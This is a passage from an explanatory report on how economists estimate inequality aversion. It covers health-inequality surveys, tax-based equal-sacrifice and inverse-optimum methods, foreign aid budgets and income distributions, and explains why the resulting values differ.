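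The answers had no detectable relation to political views. This is surprising because party strongly predicted the weights in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment with money. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people already have political positions about income but not about life satisfaction.

### Years of healthy life

Health economists have been estimating the same parameter for longer, because health services must often choose between the treatment that produces the most health and the one that helps the least healthy. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted years, which count a year of illness as less than a full year. The exponent they estimate from these surveys is γ only if every healthy year adds the same amount to a person's lifetime well-being.

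For *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2016), Robson, Asaria and colleagues told respondents that the poorest fifth of people can expect 62 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 74. Programme A would add 3 years for the poorest fifth and 7 for the richest. Programme B would add 3 years for the richest fifth, and its gain for the poorest fell by one year per question, from 8 in the first question to 2 in the seventh.

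The median respondent still chose B when it gave the poorest 4 years, but switched to A when B gave them only 3. Robson and colleagues place the point of indifference halfway, at 3.5 years. The median respondent would therefore take four years from each person in the richest fifth to give half a year more to each person in the poorest. The two programmes are equally good when the exponent is 10.95. With that exponent, a small gain to the poorest fifth at the starting levels has about 7 times the weight of the same gain to the richest, since (74/62)^10.95 ≈ 7.

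Later researchers repeated the survey in other countries. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (*Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, 2025) described the two groups by several kinds of social disadvantage instead of income alone. Robson, Harlass and Brück (*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, 2026) asked every respondent about two anonymous groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths.

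| Country and number of answers used | Healthy years, worse-off and better-off fifth | Median exponent | Weight on the worse-off fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 244 | 62 and 74 | 10.95 | 7.0 |
| United States, 1,290 | 59 and 69 | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| Netherlands, 472 | 62 and 74 | 5.36 | 2.6 |

In the Dutch survey, median aversion to health inequality was the same whether the groups were anonymous or described as rich and poor. About half of respondents treated the two cases alike, while 31 percent gave extra weight to the poor because they were poor and 18 percent gave extra weight to the rich. The median respondent was therefore averse to inequality in health itself rather than to the poverty that goes with it.

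### Why a narrow range produces large exponents

An exponent of 10.95 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.34 that Capozza and Srinivasan found for income, because the better-off fifth in England has only 1.19 times as many healthy years as the worse-off fifth. Even doubling the worse-off group's weight relative to the better-off group's requires an exponent of 3.9. Layard and Oparina's 0.48 would give the worse-off group only 9 percent more weight.

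The American result shows the same effect. The median respondents in England and the United States switched programmes at the same question. The American exponent is higher, at 12.12 compared with 10.95, only because the ratio between the two groups' healthy years is smaller in the American survey, at 1.17. The American weight at the starting levels is slightly lower, so the higher exponent does not show that Americans care more about inequality in health.

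The size of the exponent also depends on the number of healthy years at which well-being is set to zero. Suppose this is 50, perhaps because respondents take the first 50 years for granted. The two English groups then have 12 and 24 years, and a weight of 7 implies an exponent of only 2.8.

A narrow range is only part of the explanation. At an income ratio of 1.19, an η of 0.34 justifies a leak of 6 percent, while the English median for health justifies a leak of 86 percent. The English respondents were far more willing to accept a smaller total than participants in bucket experiments about money. They may have been thinking about the 12-year gap instead of the ratio. Robson and colleagues also fitted the absolute function associated with Kolm to the English answers and got a similar weight of 6.2.

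For the same reason, these exponents should not be applied outside the range over which they were estimated. The survey compares averages, each for a fifth of the population, but individual lifespans vary much more. With an exponent of 10.95, an extra year for someone who would otherwise have 31 healthy years counts about 2,000 times as much as one for someone who would have 62, a weighting that respondents were never asked to accept.

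The exponent is also very sensitive to the answers. The table below shows how many years of total health a respondent in the Dutch survey is willing to give up for equality, and the exponent each answer implies.

| Years given up | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 10.9 | no limit |

The Dutch and English medians are 2.5 and 3.5 years, a difference large enough to double the exponent, which can change a decision. English health economists compared two equally costly ways to remind people about bowel cancer screening. Reminders for everyone would add 4,000 quality-adjusted years per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at deprived areas would add 3,850. The targeted reminders are the better choice when the exponent is above 8, which it is at the English median but not at the Dutch one.

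### Answers that no exponent can describe

In the sixth question, both programmes give the poorest fifth 3 years, but Programme B gives the richest fifth 3 years instead of the 7 they get under A. Choosing B makes the richest worse off and helps nobody, yet 27 percent of respondents in England chose it. In two Spanish studies, the median respondent chose the more equal programme every time, so the researchers could not calculate an exponent. In an earlier English survey, Dolan and Tsuchiya obtained an exponent of 28.9.

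Some of these respondents may have objected to any widening of the gap. Others may have been comparing the gains rather than how healthy each group ends up, since in the sixth question B gives both groups exactly 3 years. Hurley and colleagues, who asked Ontario residents about health as well as income, avoided this problem by showing final levels of health without the starting levels or the gains.

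Careless answers also distort the results. A person who clicks B seven times without reading appears infinitely averse to inequality, and one who clicks A seven times appears to favour the better off. Slejko and colleagues discarded 774 responses that fitted no consistent pattern. The Dutch researchers were stricter and kept only the 472 of 1,101 people who could read a graph, understood the task, took at least five minutes and answered consistently. The better answers contained fewer extreme patterns. Confusion therefore pushes choices between health programmes towards the extremes, whereas it pushes ratings of life satisfaction towards a γ of zero. The filtering probably makes the Dutch median the most reliable of the three, but the remaining sample may differ from the population in ways that reweighting by age, sex and education can't correct.

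### Whether aversion depends on the good

The economist James Tobin used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that some goods, such as health care, should be shared more equally than income. *Specific Egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024) examines whether people's aversion to inequality differs across domains in this way. To answer this, researchers need to ask the same people about several goods, preferably in the same format.

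Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked 913 Americans about both health risks and income. Most respondents read about a state with two identical regions and two plans to clean up pollution. The first plan would leave a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 in one region and 9 in 1,000 in the other. The second would leave a risk of 5 in 1,000 in both. Each time a respondent chose the second plan, its risk rose, first to 6 in 1,000, then to 7, and so on.

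Because risk is bad, the isoelastic function has to be modified. Cropper and colleagues score a distribution of risks as −Σ x^(1+α)/(1+α), which gives a small reduction in a risk x the weight x^α. Risks of 1 and 9 are then as bad as two equal risks of [(1^(1+α) + 9^(1+α))/2]^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1, this equal risk is the square root of 41, or about 6.4.

The median respondent accepted an equal risk of about 7.5, which is 50 percent more cancer than under the unequal plan and implies an α of 2.8. The mean was 6.1, with an α of 0.72, but it excludes the 29 percent of respondents who always chose equality, even at a risk of 9 in both regions. Among people who answered four comprehension questions correctly, 24 percent always chose equality.

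In leaky-bucket questions about income, the same respondents had a mean η of 0.21 and a median of 0.07. For equality, they would give up 2 to 5 percent of average income but would accept 22 to 50 percent more health risk. Political views strongly predicted answers about income but did not predict answers about risk after controlling for other characteristics. This is consistent with what Cooper and colleagues found for life satisfaction.

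Cropper and colleagues conclude that people are more averse to inequality in health risks than in income. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they used a different method for each, a leaky bucket for income and a choice between two distributions for health. These methods give very different values even when both are used for income, so the difference in method alone could produce a gap of this size.

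The choice of unit matters even more here than for lifespans. With an α of 0.72, reducing the higher risk has about 4.9 times the weight of reducing the lower one. The same two regions have survival chances of 99.1 and 99.9 percent, and an isoelastic function of those chances needs an exponent of about 197 to produce the same ratio.

The answers are also hard to interpret as giving priority to the worse off. An equal risk of 7 in 1,000 causes 40 percent more cancers than risks of 1 and 9, and each person who falls ill is equally badly off under either plan. A prioritarian who judges policies by how people's lives turn out, as Adler does, would reject the equal plan whatever the value of γ. Many respondents seem to have cared about equal chances instead, including one who wrote that choosing one region over another "isn't fair".

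## Values inferred from taxes and foreign aid

Survey answers rarely cost the respondent money, whereas taxes and foreign aid transfer real money from some people to others. Economists have inferred η from tax schedules and aid budgets by assuming what the government was trying to do and finding the value that would make its decisions consistent with that aim. Income taxes usually give values between 1 and 2, foreign aid gives values below 1, and some tax systems fit no positive value. The results depend heavily on the assumed aim.

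### Equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equality of taxation means equality of sacrifice. On one reading, a fair tax takes the same amount of utility from everyone. If Y is a person's income and T the tax on it, U(Y) − U(Y − T) is the same at every income. Suppose a person on 20,000 pays 2,000. With η = 1, an equal sacrifice for a person on 100,000 is 10,000, which is also 10 percent of income. With η = 2, it is about 35,700, and with η = 0.5, about 4,500. An economist who knows both tax bills can calculate η from them.

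Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, do this with tax rates. If utility is isoelastic, differentiating the equal-sacrifice condition gives

Y^(−η) = (1 − m)·(Y − T)^(−η),

where m is the marginal tax rate, the rate on the last pound earned. Dividing by (Y − T)^(−η) leaves (1 − t)^η = 1 − m, where t is the average tax rate T/Y. Taking logarithms gives

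η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − t).

A marginal tax rate of 40 percent and an average tax rate of 25 percent imply an η of ln 0.60 / ln 0.75, or about 1.8.

The formula gives exactly 1 when the marginal and average rates are equal, as they are under a flat tax with no allowance. A progressive income tax has a marginal rate above its average rate, so it always yields an η above 1, whatever the government's motives. An η below 1 makes the equal-sacrifice tax regressive, as do many plausible utility functions, according to Young in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle*.

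A simple tax can also imply very different values of η at different incomes. If the first 10,000 of income is untaxed and the rest is taxed at 20 percent, η is 6.6 for a person on 12,000, 2.1 for a person on 20,000 and 1.06 for a person on 200,000. A single estimate for a whole country therefore depends on which taxpayers it counts.

Groom and Maddison estimated η from British tax data for nine tax years between 2000 and 2010. They calculated the average and marginal tax rates for a single person with the mean earnings of each earnings band, then fitted one η to all 134 observations. The estimate was 1.27 when every band counted equally and 1.52 (standard error 0.05) when they weighted the bands by number of taxpayers. The unweighted estimate is probably lower because it gives a small band of very high earners, whose average tax rate is close to their marginal rate, as much influence as a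 band containing millions of people. Leaving out national insurance contributions, a second tax on earnings, raised the weighted estimate to 1.63. For a worker on the average production wage, η averaged 1.45 between 1948 and 2007.

They then pooled the equal-sacrifice estimate with four others, based on households' saving, spending on food, purchases of insurance and data on subjective well-being. Households that strongly dislike uneven consumption hardly change their spending plans when interest rates rise. The size of this response in the saving data implied an η of 1.58. The five estimates did not differ significantly. Their pooled value was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, the value in official British guidance at the time.

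A utilitarian can use the pooled value directly as η, but for a prioritarian the evidence on saving, food and insurance is only about the elasticity of marginal utility, η_u. The tax data add little evidence against a value of 1, because the method gives a value above 1 whenever the tax is progressive. The saving estimate is more informative because its method does not force the value above 1, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.18 to 1.99.

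Young (1990), in *Progressive Taxation and Equal Sacrifice*, tested whether American tax schedules from 1957 to 1987 were consistent with equal sacrifice. The top rate fell from 91 to 38.5 percent over that period, yet the principle explained the distribution of the tax burden quite well in most years. Schedules with very different top rates can each fit the principle with a different η, so this result is stronger evidence for equal sacrifice than for any particular value of η. The schedule that followed the 1986 tax reform fitted badly, perhaps because the reformers cared a lot about reducing the number of tax brackets.

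### Objections to equal sacrifice

This method estimates the η of a utility function by assuming that taxes impose equal sacrifice, not that they maximise a social welfare function. For the two taxpayers in the earlier example, with η = 2, equal sacrifice collects 2,000 from the person on 20,000 and about 35,700 from the person on 100,000. A planner who maximised the isoelastic total with the same η, and ignored incentives, would take the whole sum of about 37,700 from the richer person, who would still have about three times as much as the poorer one. A government that taxes by equal sacrifice with η = 2 is therefore not maximising a social welfare function with η = 2.

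*Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation* (Tuomala and Weinzierl, 2020) describes a survey in which most American respondents preferred an equal-sacrifice tax to the more redistributive tax that a utilitarian would choose. This is a good reason to take equal sacrifice seriously as a description of what people want from taxes, but it gives little support for using an η inferred from equal sacrifice in the kind of calculation those respondents rejected.

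Del Campo and colleagues, citing the economists Kristoffer Berg and Paolo Piacquadio, note that equal sacrifice can also conflict with the Pareto principle. This principle holds that a policy is better if it is better for everyone. Suppose one tax lowers two people's utility by 3 units each, while another raises the same revenue but lowers one person's utility by 1 unit and the other's by 2. This can happen if the first tax discourages more work. Both people prefer the second tax, but a strict equal-sacrifice rule selects the first because its burdens are equal.

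The formula also treats earnings before tax as fixed. It cannot be applied to people who pay no income tax or receive more in benefits than they pay in tax, because they sacrifice nothing and so violate the assumption of equal sacrifice. Researchers leave them out, so the estimate of η comes from a sample without many of the poorest people, whose treatment matters most to a prioritarian. Groom and Maddison add that nobody can test whether sacrifices are equal without first assuming a utility function.

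### The inverse optimum

A second method, called the inverse-optimum method, accounts for how people respond to taxes. Optimal tax theory starts with a social welfare function and derives the best tax system, given that people earn less, or report less income, when rates rise. The inverse-optimum method reverses this calculation by assuming that the existing system is the best available and solving for the weights that would make it so.

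The top tax rate gives the simplest example. Suppose a 40 percent rate applies to income above 100,000, and people above that line earn 300,000 on average. If the government raises the rate by one point and nobody reacts, they each pay an average of 2,000 more, which is 1 percent of the 200,000 above the line. But they now keep 59 percent of each extra unit of income instead of 60, a fall of about 1.7 percent. How much their taxable income falls in response depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which it changes when the share they keep changes by 1 percent. Gruber and Saez estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for Americans with incomes above $100,000. At that value, average income falls by about 2,850, which costs the government 1,140 in tax at the 40 percent rate and leaves only 860 of the 2,000.

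This is a leaky bucket with a leak of 57 percent. A government that leaves the rate at 40 percent, and would neither raise nor lower it, must value 2,000 in the hands of top earners as much as 860 of public money. Its weight on a unit of money for top earners, relative to a unit of public money, is therefore 0.43. In general the weight is

g = 1 − a·e·τ/(1 − τ),

where τ is the top rate, e is the elasticity, and a is the average income of top earners divided by the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. In the example, a is 300,000/200,000, or 1.5. A lower a means a longer tail of very high incomes, so a rate increase raises more money for the same discouragement.

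Turning g into η requires deciding who benefits from public money. Gaspar and colleagues show that if the government would spend the next dollar on poor people and gives them a weight of 1, the weight on the rich is one minus the leak. The isoelastic formula then gives η = ln(1/g) / ln(R/P), where R and P are the disposable incomes of the rich and the poor. The table assumes that top earners have ten times the recipients' disposable income. It compares the elasticity of 0.57 with 0.17, which the Adam Smith Institute's *Calculating the optimal progessive income tax* gives for a broader definition of income with no deductions.

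| Top rate | Weight on top earners, e = 0.57 | η | Weight on top earners, e = 0.17 | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 60% | −0.28 | none | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 70% | −1.00 | none | 0.41 | 0.39 |

With the higher elasticity, the weight reaches zero at a top rate of 54 percent, where a further increase would raise no more revenue. At that elasticity, every η of 0.84 or more corresponds to a top rate between 50 and 54 percent. With the lower elasticity, the weight reaches zero at 80 percent. An error of a few points in the effective tax rate, or a modest error in the elasticity, can therefore change the inferred η from an ordinary value to an extreme one.

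The elasticity also depends partly on tax law, which the government can change. High earners can reduce their taxable income more easily when the law offers many deductions. A government that wanted to tax them more heavily could first remove these deductions, but the calculation above treats the deductions as fixed.

### What the inverse-optimum studies found

Nicholas Stern's 1977 study was one of the first to use the method. He considered several kinds of evidence, and Groom and Maddison report that he favoured an η of about 2, with a possible range of 1 to 10. He hoped his discussion would stop readers from using such numbers directly in cost-benefit analysis.

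Vidar Christiansen and Eilev Jansen applied the same logic to Norwegian taxes on goods in 1978. As an illustration, suppose that raising another krone from a tax on food costs consumers 1.10 kroner, while raising it from a tax on luxuries costs them 1.30. A planner who gave everyone equal weight would raise the food tax and cut the luxury tax. A government content with both taxes must give food buyers about 18 percent more weight than luxury buyers. If luxury buyers have twice the income of food buyers, this implies that η is about 0.24. Tuomala and Weinzierl report that the inequality aversion implicit in the Norwegian system was quite far from the utilitarian value of zero.

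François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro later used data on individual French households to estimate how weights change at each income instead of assuming a constant η. Olivier Bargain and co-authors compared 17 European countries with the United States, allowing for differences in how people's work responds to taxes. Gaspar and colleagues express these results as values of η below 1 for the United States and most of Southern Europe, around 1 for Britain, Ireland, Finland and continental Europe, and between 1 and 3 for Belgium and Scandinavia. These country groups look plausible, but among people with low incomes the weights did not always fall as income rose, a pattern that no isoelastic function with a positive η can reproduce.

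For the United States, several inferences from the size of the leak give low values of η. In 1983 Arnold Harberger argued that η must be below 0.5. The richest tenth of Americans had nine times the income of the poorest tenth, so at an η of 0.5 a dollar for the poorest would be worth three times as much as a dollar for the richest. Redistribution would then be worthwhile until two-thirds of each dollar leaked away, but the country stopped long before that. Economists at the time thought taxes wasted only about 10 cents per dollar. If Americans stopped at a leak of 10 percent, η was about 0.05. Nathaniel Hendren later put the leak at 34 to 56 percent for transfers from households earning over $400,000 to low-paid workers who receive a tax credit. If those workers have a twentieth of the income, the same reasoning gives an η of 0.14 to 0.27. Much of the increase in the inferred η since Harberger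 comes from a new estimate of how people respond to taxes rather than a change in values.

### Weights that favour the better off

Tuomala and Weinzierl tried to separate priority for the worse off from the diminishing marginal utility of money. For each country, they took published inverse-optimum weights at several points in the income distribution and looked for combinations of η_u and a prioritarian parameter that would reproduce them. The prioritarian part was an exponential function of utility, whose parameter was positive for priority to the worse off, zero for utilitarianism and negative for priority to the better off.

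In nearly every country, the weights on people with fairly high incomes were too large for a function that gives strong priority to the worse off. A positive parameter fit the weights only if η_u was well below 1, a standard benchmark in economics. For the United States, almost every value of η_u required a negative parameter. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) reports weights whose best-fitting curve slopes upward, so an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to someone richer, which is inconsistent with any inequality aversion.

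Part of this result may come from Tuomala and Weinzierl's choice of functions. They measure utility from consumption above a minimum acceptable level, so the value of extra money falls very steeply just above that minimum. The utility function then accounts for most of the extra weight on poor people, leaving little to attribute to the prioritarian part. The flat weights at higher incomes are harder to attribute to this choice, because they appear in the original estimates before anyone fits a curve.

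A negative weight, as in the table above, is a different failure. It implies that the government taxes top earners beyond the point where revenue peaks, which makes them worse off and collects less money for everyone else. Such a rate is never optimal even under leximin, the most egalitarian limit of the isoelastic family, because lowering it would benefit both groups.

Tuomala and Weinzierl suggest that governments may combine several principles. The public finance economist Richard Musgrave said he would give about a quarter of the weight to people's entitlement to their own earnings and three quarters to helping the worst off. A government with this mixture would care a lot about the poorest but little about redistribution among everyone else. Fitting a single η to the resulting taxes gives an average that describes neither principle.

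### Foreign aid

In 2010, Richard Tol applied the leaky bucket to foreign aid budgets to estimate aversion to inequality between countries. He considered the share of aid lost on the way unobservable, so he calculated η for losses from zero to 95 percent. Del Campo and colleagues collected published estimates of the loss, which averaged 79 percent. With that figure, Tol's data imply an η of 0.55 for 1965 and 0.39 for 2005.

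Del Campo and colleagues also made their own estimates for aid to schools in Zambia. For British aid, they report a leak of 89 percent and an η of 0.54. These figures imply that the average person in Britain consumed about 60 times as much as the average person in Zambia, since ln(1/0.11) / ln 60 is 0.54. Estimates of η for the other donors ranged from 0.52 for Norway to 0.74 for Japan, which had a reported leak of 94 percent.

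These numbers depend on very few measurements. Eleven of the fifteen leakage figures behind the 79 percent average come from a single study of Zambian education. Averaging within each of the four studies first lowers the mean loss to about 64 percent. One of the other studies found that 8 percent of World Bank aid to a group of 22 countries leaked, which implies an η of 0.02 at a consumption ratio of 60.

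The estimates also assume that donors knew how much of their aid would be lost. A government that expected half its money to reach Zambian schools revealed an η of only 0.17, even if 89 percent later disappeared. If donors did know about the 89 percent loss, their giving implies that η is at least 0.54, and their unwillingness to give more implies that it is no higher. The second inference holds only if the size of the aid budget reflects a considered judgement about how much is enough.

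Partiality toward compatriots is a more serious problem for the interpretation. If the British government applied the tax-based η of 1.5 to everybody in the world, it would keep giving aid, even with 89 percent of it lost, until Britons consumed only about 4.4 times as much as Zambians. In fact it gives much less. This could be because its η for poverty abroad is 0.54, or because its η is 1.5 everywhere but it gives a Zambian only 2 percent of the weight of a Briton with the same consumption. Both explanations predict the same decision at the margin. An isoelastic function gives equal weight to equally poor people, so an economist who uses it will record any indifference to foreigners as low inequality aversion.

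Evidence from other policies shows that the inferred η depends heavily on the principle chosen. Evans (2008), in *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK*, found values close to 1 from British foreign aid, modified tax data and proposed fines that rise with the offender's income. A fine that takes the same percentage of everyone's income implies an η of exactly 1 if it is meant to impose an equal sacrifice.

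### Kot's estimates for 55 countries

Data on leaks and tax schedules are scarce outside rich countries. The method in *The atlas of inequality aversion* (Kot and Paradowski, 2022) requires only the distribution of disposable income. Kot and Paradowski used it to produce 388 estimates for 55 countries from surveys between 1967 and 2018. The estimates range from 0.97 for Peru in 2004 to 3.8 for Egypt in 1999, and 90 percent are below 2.5.

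Their method, which Stanislaw Kot proposed in 2020, assumes that a country's income distribution reveals its attitude to inequality, because voters and governments could have chosen a different distribution. It also assumes that incomes follow a smooth curve called the generalised beta distribution of the second kind. For a very low income x, the share of people with incomes below x is then roughly proportional to x^m, where m depends on the country. A high m means very few people have incomes near zero.

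If a smooth curve extends all the way to zero income, average social welfare becomes infinitely negative once η reaches m + 1, because the penalty for low incomes grows faster than the number of people shrinks as income approaches zero. Kot and Paradowski therefore restrict η to between 0 and m + 1 and, with no information about where in this interval it lies, choose the midpoint. If m is 2, the interval runs from 0 to 3 and the estimate is 1.5.

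The upper limit on η comes from the curve rather than the country's actual incomes. As Kot and Paradowski acknowledge, any real population is finite, so if all its incomes are positive, its total social welfare is finite for every η. The midpoint is used only because nothing is known about which values in the range are more likely. If every value between 0 and 3 is equally likely, an estimate of 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.87. Because m is positive, the method cannot give a value below 0.5 whatever the data, which rules out most of the estimates from leaky-bucket experiments.

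The numbers are better understood as a measure of how few people have incomes near zero, which may depend as much on family structure, farming or survey design as on attitudes to inequality. Kot and Paradowski found no relation between η and a country's average income, and no significant difference between the averages for North America and sub-Saharan Africa. Peter Lambert and co-authors had earlier inferred η from income distributions by assuming that every country has the same Atkinson index when the index is calculated with that country's own η. Their estimates for 96 countries ranged from 0.19 to 193, depending on the index value they assumed.

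### From existing policy to the right value

A government's η could be wrong even if economists measured it perfectly. Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people think is good. They point out that if all existing policies are bad, inferring η from them only perpetuates the mistake.

The British economists Frank Cowell and Karen Gardiner defend tax-based values because governments must justify taxes to voters. This defence has some merit, since a schedule that most voters considered outrageous would be hard to maintain for decades. But voters accept or reject a government as a whole, and people with money and good lobbyists have more influence over the details of a tax bill than others. If a rich minority uses its influence to get the top rate cut from 50 to 40 percent, the inferred η falls from 0.84 to 0.37 at the higher elasticity in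 the table, even though nobody's view of inequality has changed.

Mistaken beliefs about incentives also distort the inferred η. Suppose a government thinks the elasticity of top incomes is 0.57 and sets a top tax rate of 40 percent, which implies an η of 0.37. An economist who believes the elasticity is 0.17 would infer an η of 0.08 from the same rate. The government would appear almost indifferent to inequality because it was pessimistic about how much revenue a higher rate would raise.

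Using these values to judge tax reforms is also circular. The inverse-optimum method finds the weights at which the existing tax system is the best available. If those weights fit exactly, no small reform of the same taxes can count as an improvement, even if the existing system is unfair.

Del Campo and colleagues give another reason to use inferred values, one that holds even if existing policies are wrong. A government that values a pound for a poor household differently in its tax and transport policies could achieve more for the poor, at the same cost to everyone else, by using the same value in both. This argument works well within a country, where the same people pay the taxes and use the roads. It is less helpful for climate policy, which affects people at home and abroad. A British analyst could use the 1.5 inferred from income tax or the 0.54 inferred from aid to Zambia, and either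 would be consistent with existing government policy.

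## Why the methods give different values

Del Campo and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of published estimates of η and found that η depends mainly on the kind of decision people face. This suggests that the estimates are not noisy measurements of a single number, which is what would justify averaging them.

### Sorting 435 estimates

The review's search of two academic databases returned 830 papers, of which 147 were read in full. After adding studies that the databases had missed, the review included 24 studies containing 435 estimates of η. It considered only peer-reviewed work and left out estimates based only on risk aversion, saving or consumer demand.

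Estimates of the inequality-aversion parameter, η, were classified by whether the choice was hypothetical or actual, by method and by type of data. The type of data made the clearest difference. When people or governments judged a whole tax system or income distribution, η was usually above 1, and most values were between 1 and 2. When an identified person, group or country paid for a transfer, η was usually below 1. Few estimates were above 3.

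The range of 1 to 2 partly reflects which studies the review covers. Many of the tax estimates come from the equal-sacrifice method, which always gives a value above 1 when the tax is progressive. Del Campo and colleagues list only two inverse-optimum studies, both from the 1970s, and omit later ones, some of which gave values below 1. One study can also contribute dozens of estimates for different years or countries, so a range based on many estimates may rest on little independent evidence.

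Del Campo and colleagues saw no difference between hypothetical and actual choices when they plotted the estimates. This is weak evidence because the two kinds of choice rarely involve the same data. For example, aid budgets are actual choices, while choices between societies are hypothetical. In Capozza and Srinivasan's direct test, hypothetical payments raised η, but by much less than the estimates differ between methods.

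In a 2021 working paper, Del Campo and colleagues also looked for a relation between η and the year, national income or national inequality, and found no robust one. Converting the estimates from income to consumption usually widens the gap between them, because richer people usually save more, which makes consumption less unequal than income. If income is proportional to consumption raised to the power ζ, an η_y for income corresponds to an η of 1 + ζ(η_y − 1) for consumption. With ζ = 1.2, an η_y of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and an η_y of 3 becomes 3.4.

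### Two questions for the same Finns

Different studies survey different people, which might explain some of the disagreement. Pirttilä and Uusitalo ruled this out by including both kinds of question in the survey they mailed to Finns in 2006. They weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, education and employment.

*Leaky Bucket in the Real World* used a leaky-bucket question about a proposed higher tax on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to help people with less than €800. Respondents read that only part of each €100 would reach the poor, because high earners might work less and administration would cost money. Each respondent saw one amount that would reach the poor, calculated for an η of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, and then answered a wage question designed for the same η.

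| Intended η | Amount that reaches the poor from €100 | For the transfer | Against it | For more equal wages | For more unequal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | 36% | 72% | 8% |
| 1 | €25 | 29% | 37% | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | 46% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | 44% | 58% | 19% |

The remaining respondents could not say. From the survey answers, Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that the median η is below 0.5 for the transfer question and above 3 for the wage question.

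Neither question locates the median. Every transfer lost at least half the money, so the survey can't establish whether more respondents would have supported one that lost only a little. Support also fell by only six percentage points when the amount reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50. Taken literally, this means only 6 percent of respondents have an η between 0.5 and 3, the range in which most economists choose their values. It seems more likely that many people supported or opposed the tax regardless of how much of it reached the poor.

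Of the 505 people who opposed the transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages. No single η can explain both answers, because opposing the transfer implies an η below the intended value and preferring the more equal wages implies an η above it. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that both questions might measure the same taste for equality, but that supporting the transfer requires a stronger taste. In that case, nearly everyone who supported the transfer should also have preferred the more equal wages. Only 72 percent did, compared with 63 percent of those who opposed the transfer.

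Even so, both answers predicted what people thought about the welfare state. Respondents who favoured the transfer or the more equal wages were more likely to want progressive taxes and higher benefits, even when told the cost (for example, that raising unemployment benefit by a tenth would cost a median earner about €5 a month in tax). The wage answer was a statistically significant predictor in nine of ten models and the transfer answer in seven. Half of the models also controlled for political views and personal circumstances. The answers therefore reflect real attitudes. But the models used the yes-or-no answers, so they do not show that either value of η is correct.

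### Loss aversion

Del Campo and colleagues suspect that people resist a transfer when they can see who will lose from it. In *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, Venmans and Groom (2021) avoided this problem by asking 363 students about choices in which nothing is transferred from a richer party to a poorer one. In one question, a company will close part of a forest to the public, either in a region with 15 percent forest cover or in one with 10 percent. A student who is indifferent between closing ten football pitches of forest in the first region and three in the second has an η of ln(10/3) / ln(15/10), or about 3. The average η was 2.9.

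Loss aversion would predict a high η here, but the experiment does not test that explanation because no version includes a transfer. Venmans and Groom compared losses of forest with gains, but in each version both regions stood to lose or both stood to gain. Switching from gains to losses had a small effect on η, and the direction of the effect varied between settings.

Capozza and Srinivasan's comparison of losses and gains is a better test. Describing the payments as a loss for the richer person lowered η by 0.14, far too little to explain the difference between 0.5 and 3.

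The Finnish answers support the same conclusion. If someone counts a lost euro λ times as heavily as a gained one, a transfer is worth making when s > λ(P/R)^η, and a researcher who ignores loss aversion underestimates η by ln λ / ln(R/P). In the Finnish question the rich have about four times as much as the poor, so counting losses double lowers the estimate by 0.5. To lower the estimate from 3 to 0.5, a lost euro would have to count as much as 32 gained ones. Loss aversion may also raise the estimate of η from the wage question, because low earners lose if the respondent chooses the unequal wages, but it would have to be very strong to explain the rest of the gap.

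### Self-interest, risk and distance

Self-interest clearly affected answers to the transfer question. Only 10 percent of Finns in the top tenth of incomes, who would have paid the tax, supported it, compared with 40 percent of those in the bottom tenth. But among people who would neither pay nor receive anything, 25 percent were in favour and 40 percent against. Their answers also imply a low η, so self-interest cannot be the main cause of the low η. Respondents' own potential gains or losses had no significant effect on their answers to the wage question.

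Fear of being poor probably raises some of the estimates from choices between societies. Costa-Font and Cowell, using representative surveys from England, find that risk aversion is one of the main influences on people's aversion to inequality in both income and health. Their average η for income is between 0.8 and 1.5, and the results vary with how the questions are asked. However, the Finns compared wages in their own country, where most knew roughly what they earned, so they had less reason to fear being poor than someone choosing for an imaginary grandchild. Their answers still imply an η at least as high.

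People may also care more about inequality at home than abroad, which could explain the low values from foreign aid, but differences in the type of question fit the evidence better.

| | An identified party pays | A whole distribution changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within one country | Below 0.5 (Finnish transfer question) | Above 3 (Finnish wage question) |
| Between countries | 0.39 to 0.74 (foreign aid) | 2 to 3 (survey by Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues) |

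Partiality toward compatriots may still lower the aid estimates, but it cannot explain why Finns gave similarly low answers about transfers to other Finns.

### Misunderstanding and the status quo

A third of the Finns could not answer the transfer question, compared with a quarter for the wage question. The transfer question states the leak outright, whereas in the wage question respondents have to work out how much total income they would give up. Some respondents may therefore have chosen equal wages without noticing the cost.

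Confusion is unlikely to explain all the high values, though. Venmans and Groom spent the first 30 minutes of each 90-minute session explaining the trade-off and testing their students on it. They also discarded inconsistent answers, and η rose from 2.9 to 3.2 when they kept only students who had never given one.

*Measuring distributional preferences* (Cowell, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2025) introduces fourteen papers on how people perceive inequality and judge fairness. Errors in perception can distort measures of these judgements. For example, someone with settled views about fairness may give answers that imply a misleading η because they cannot tell from three wages how much poorer a country would become.

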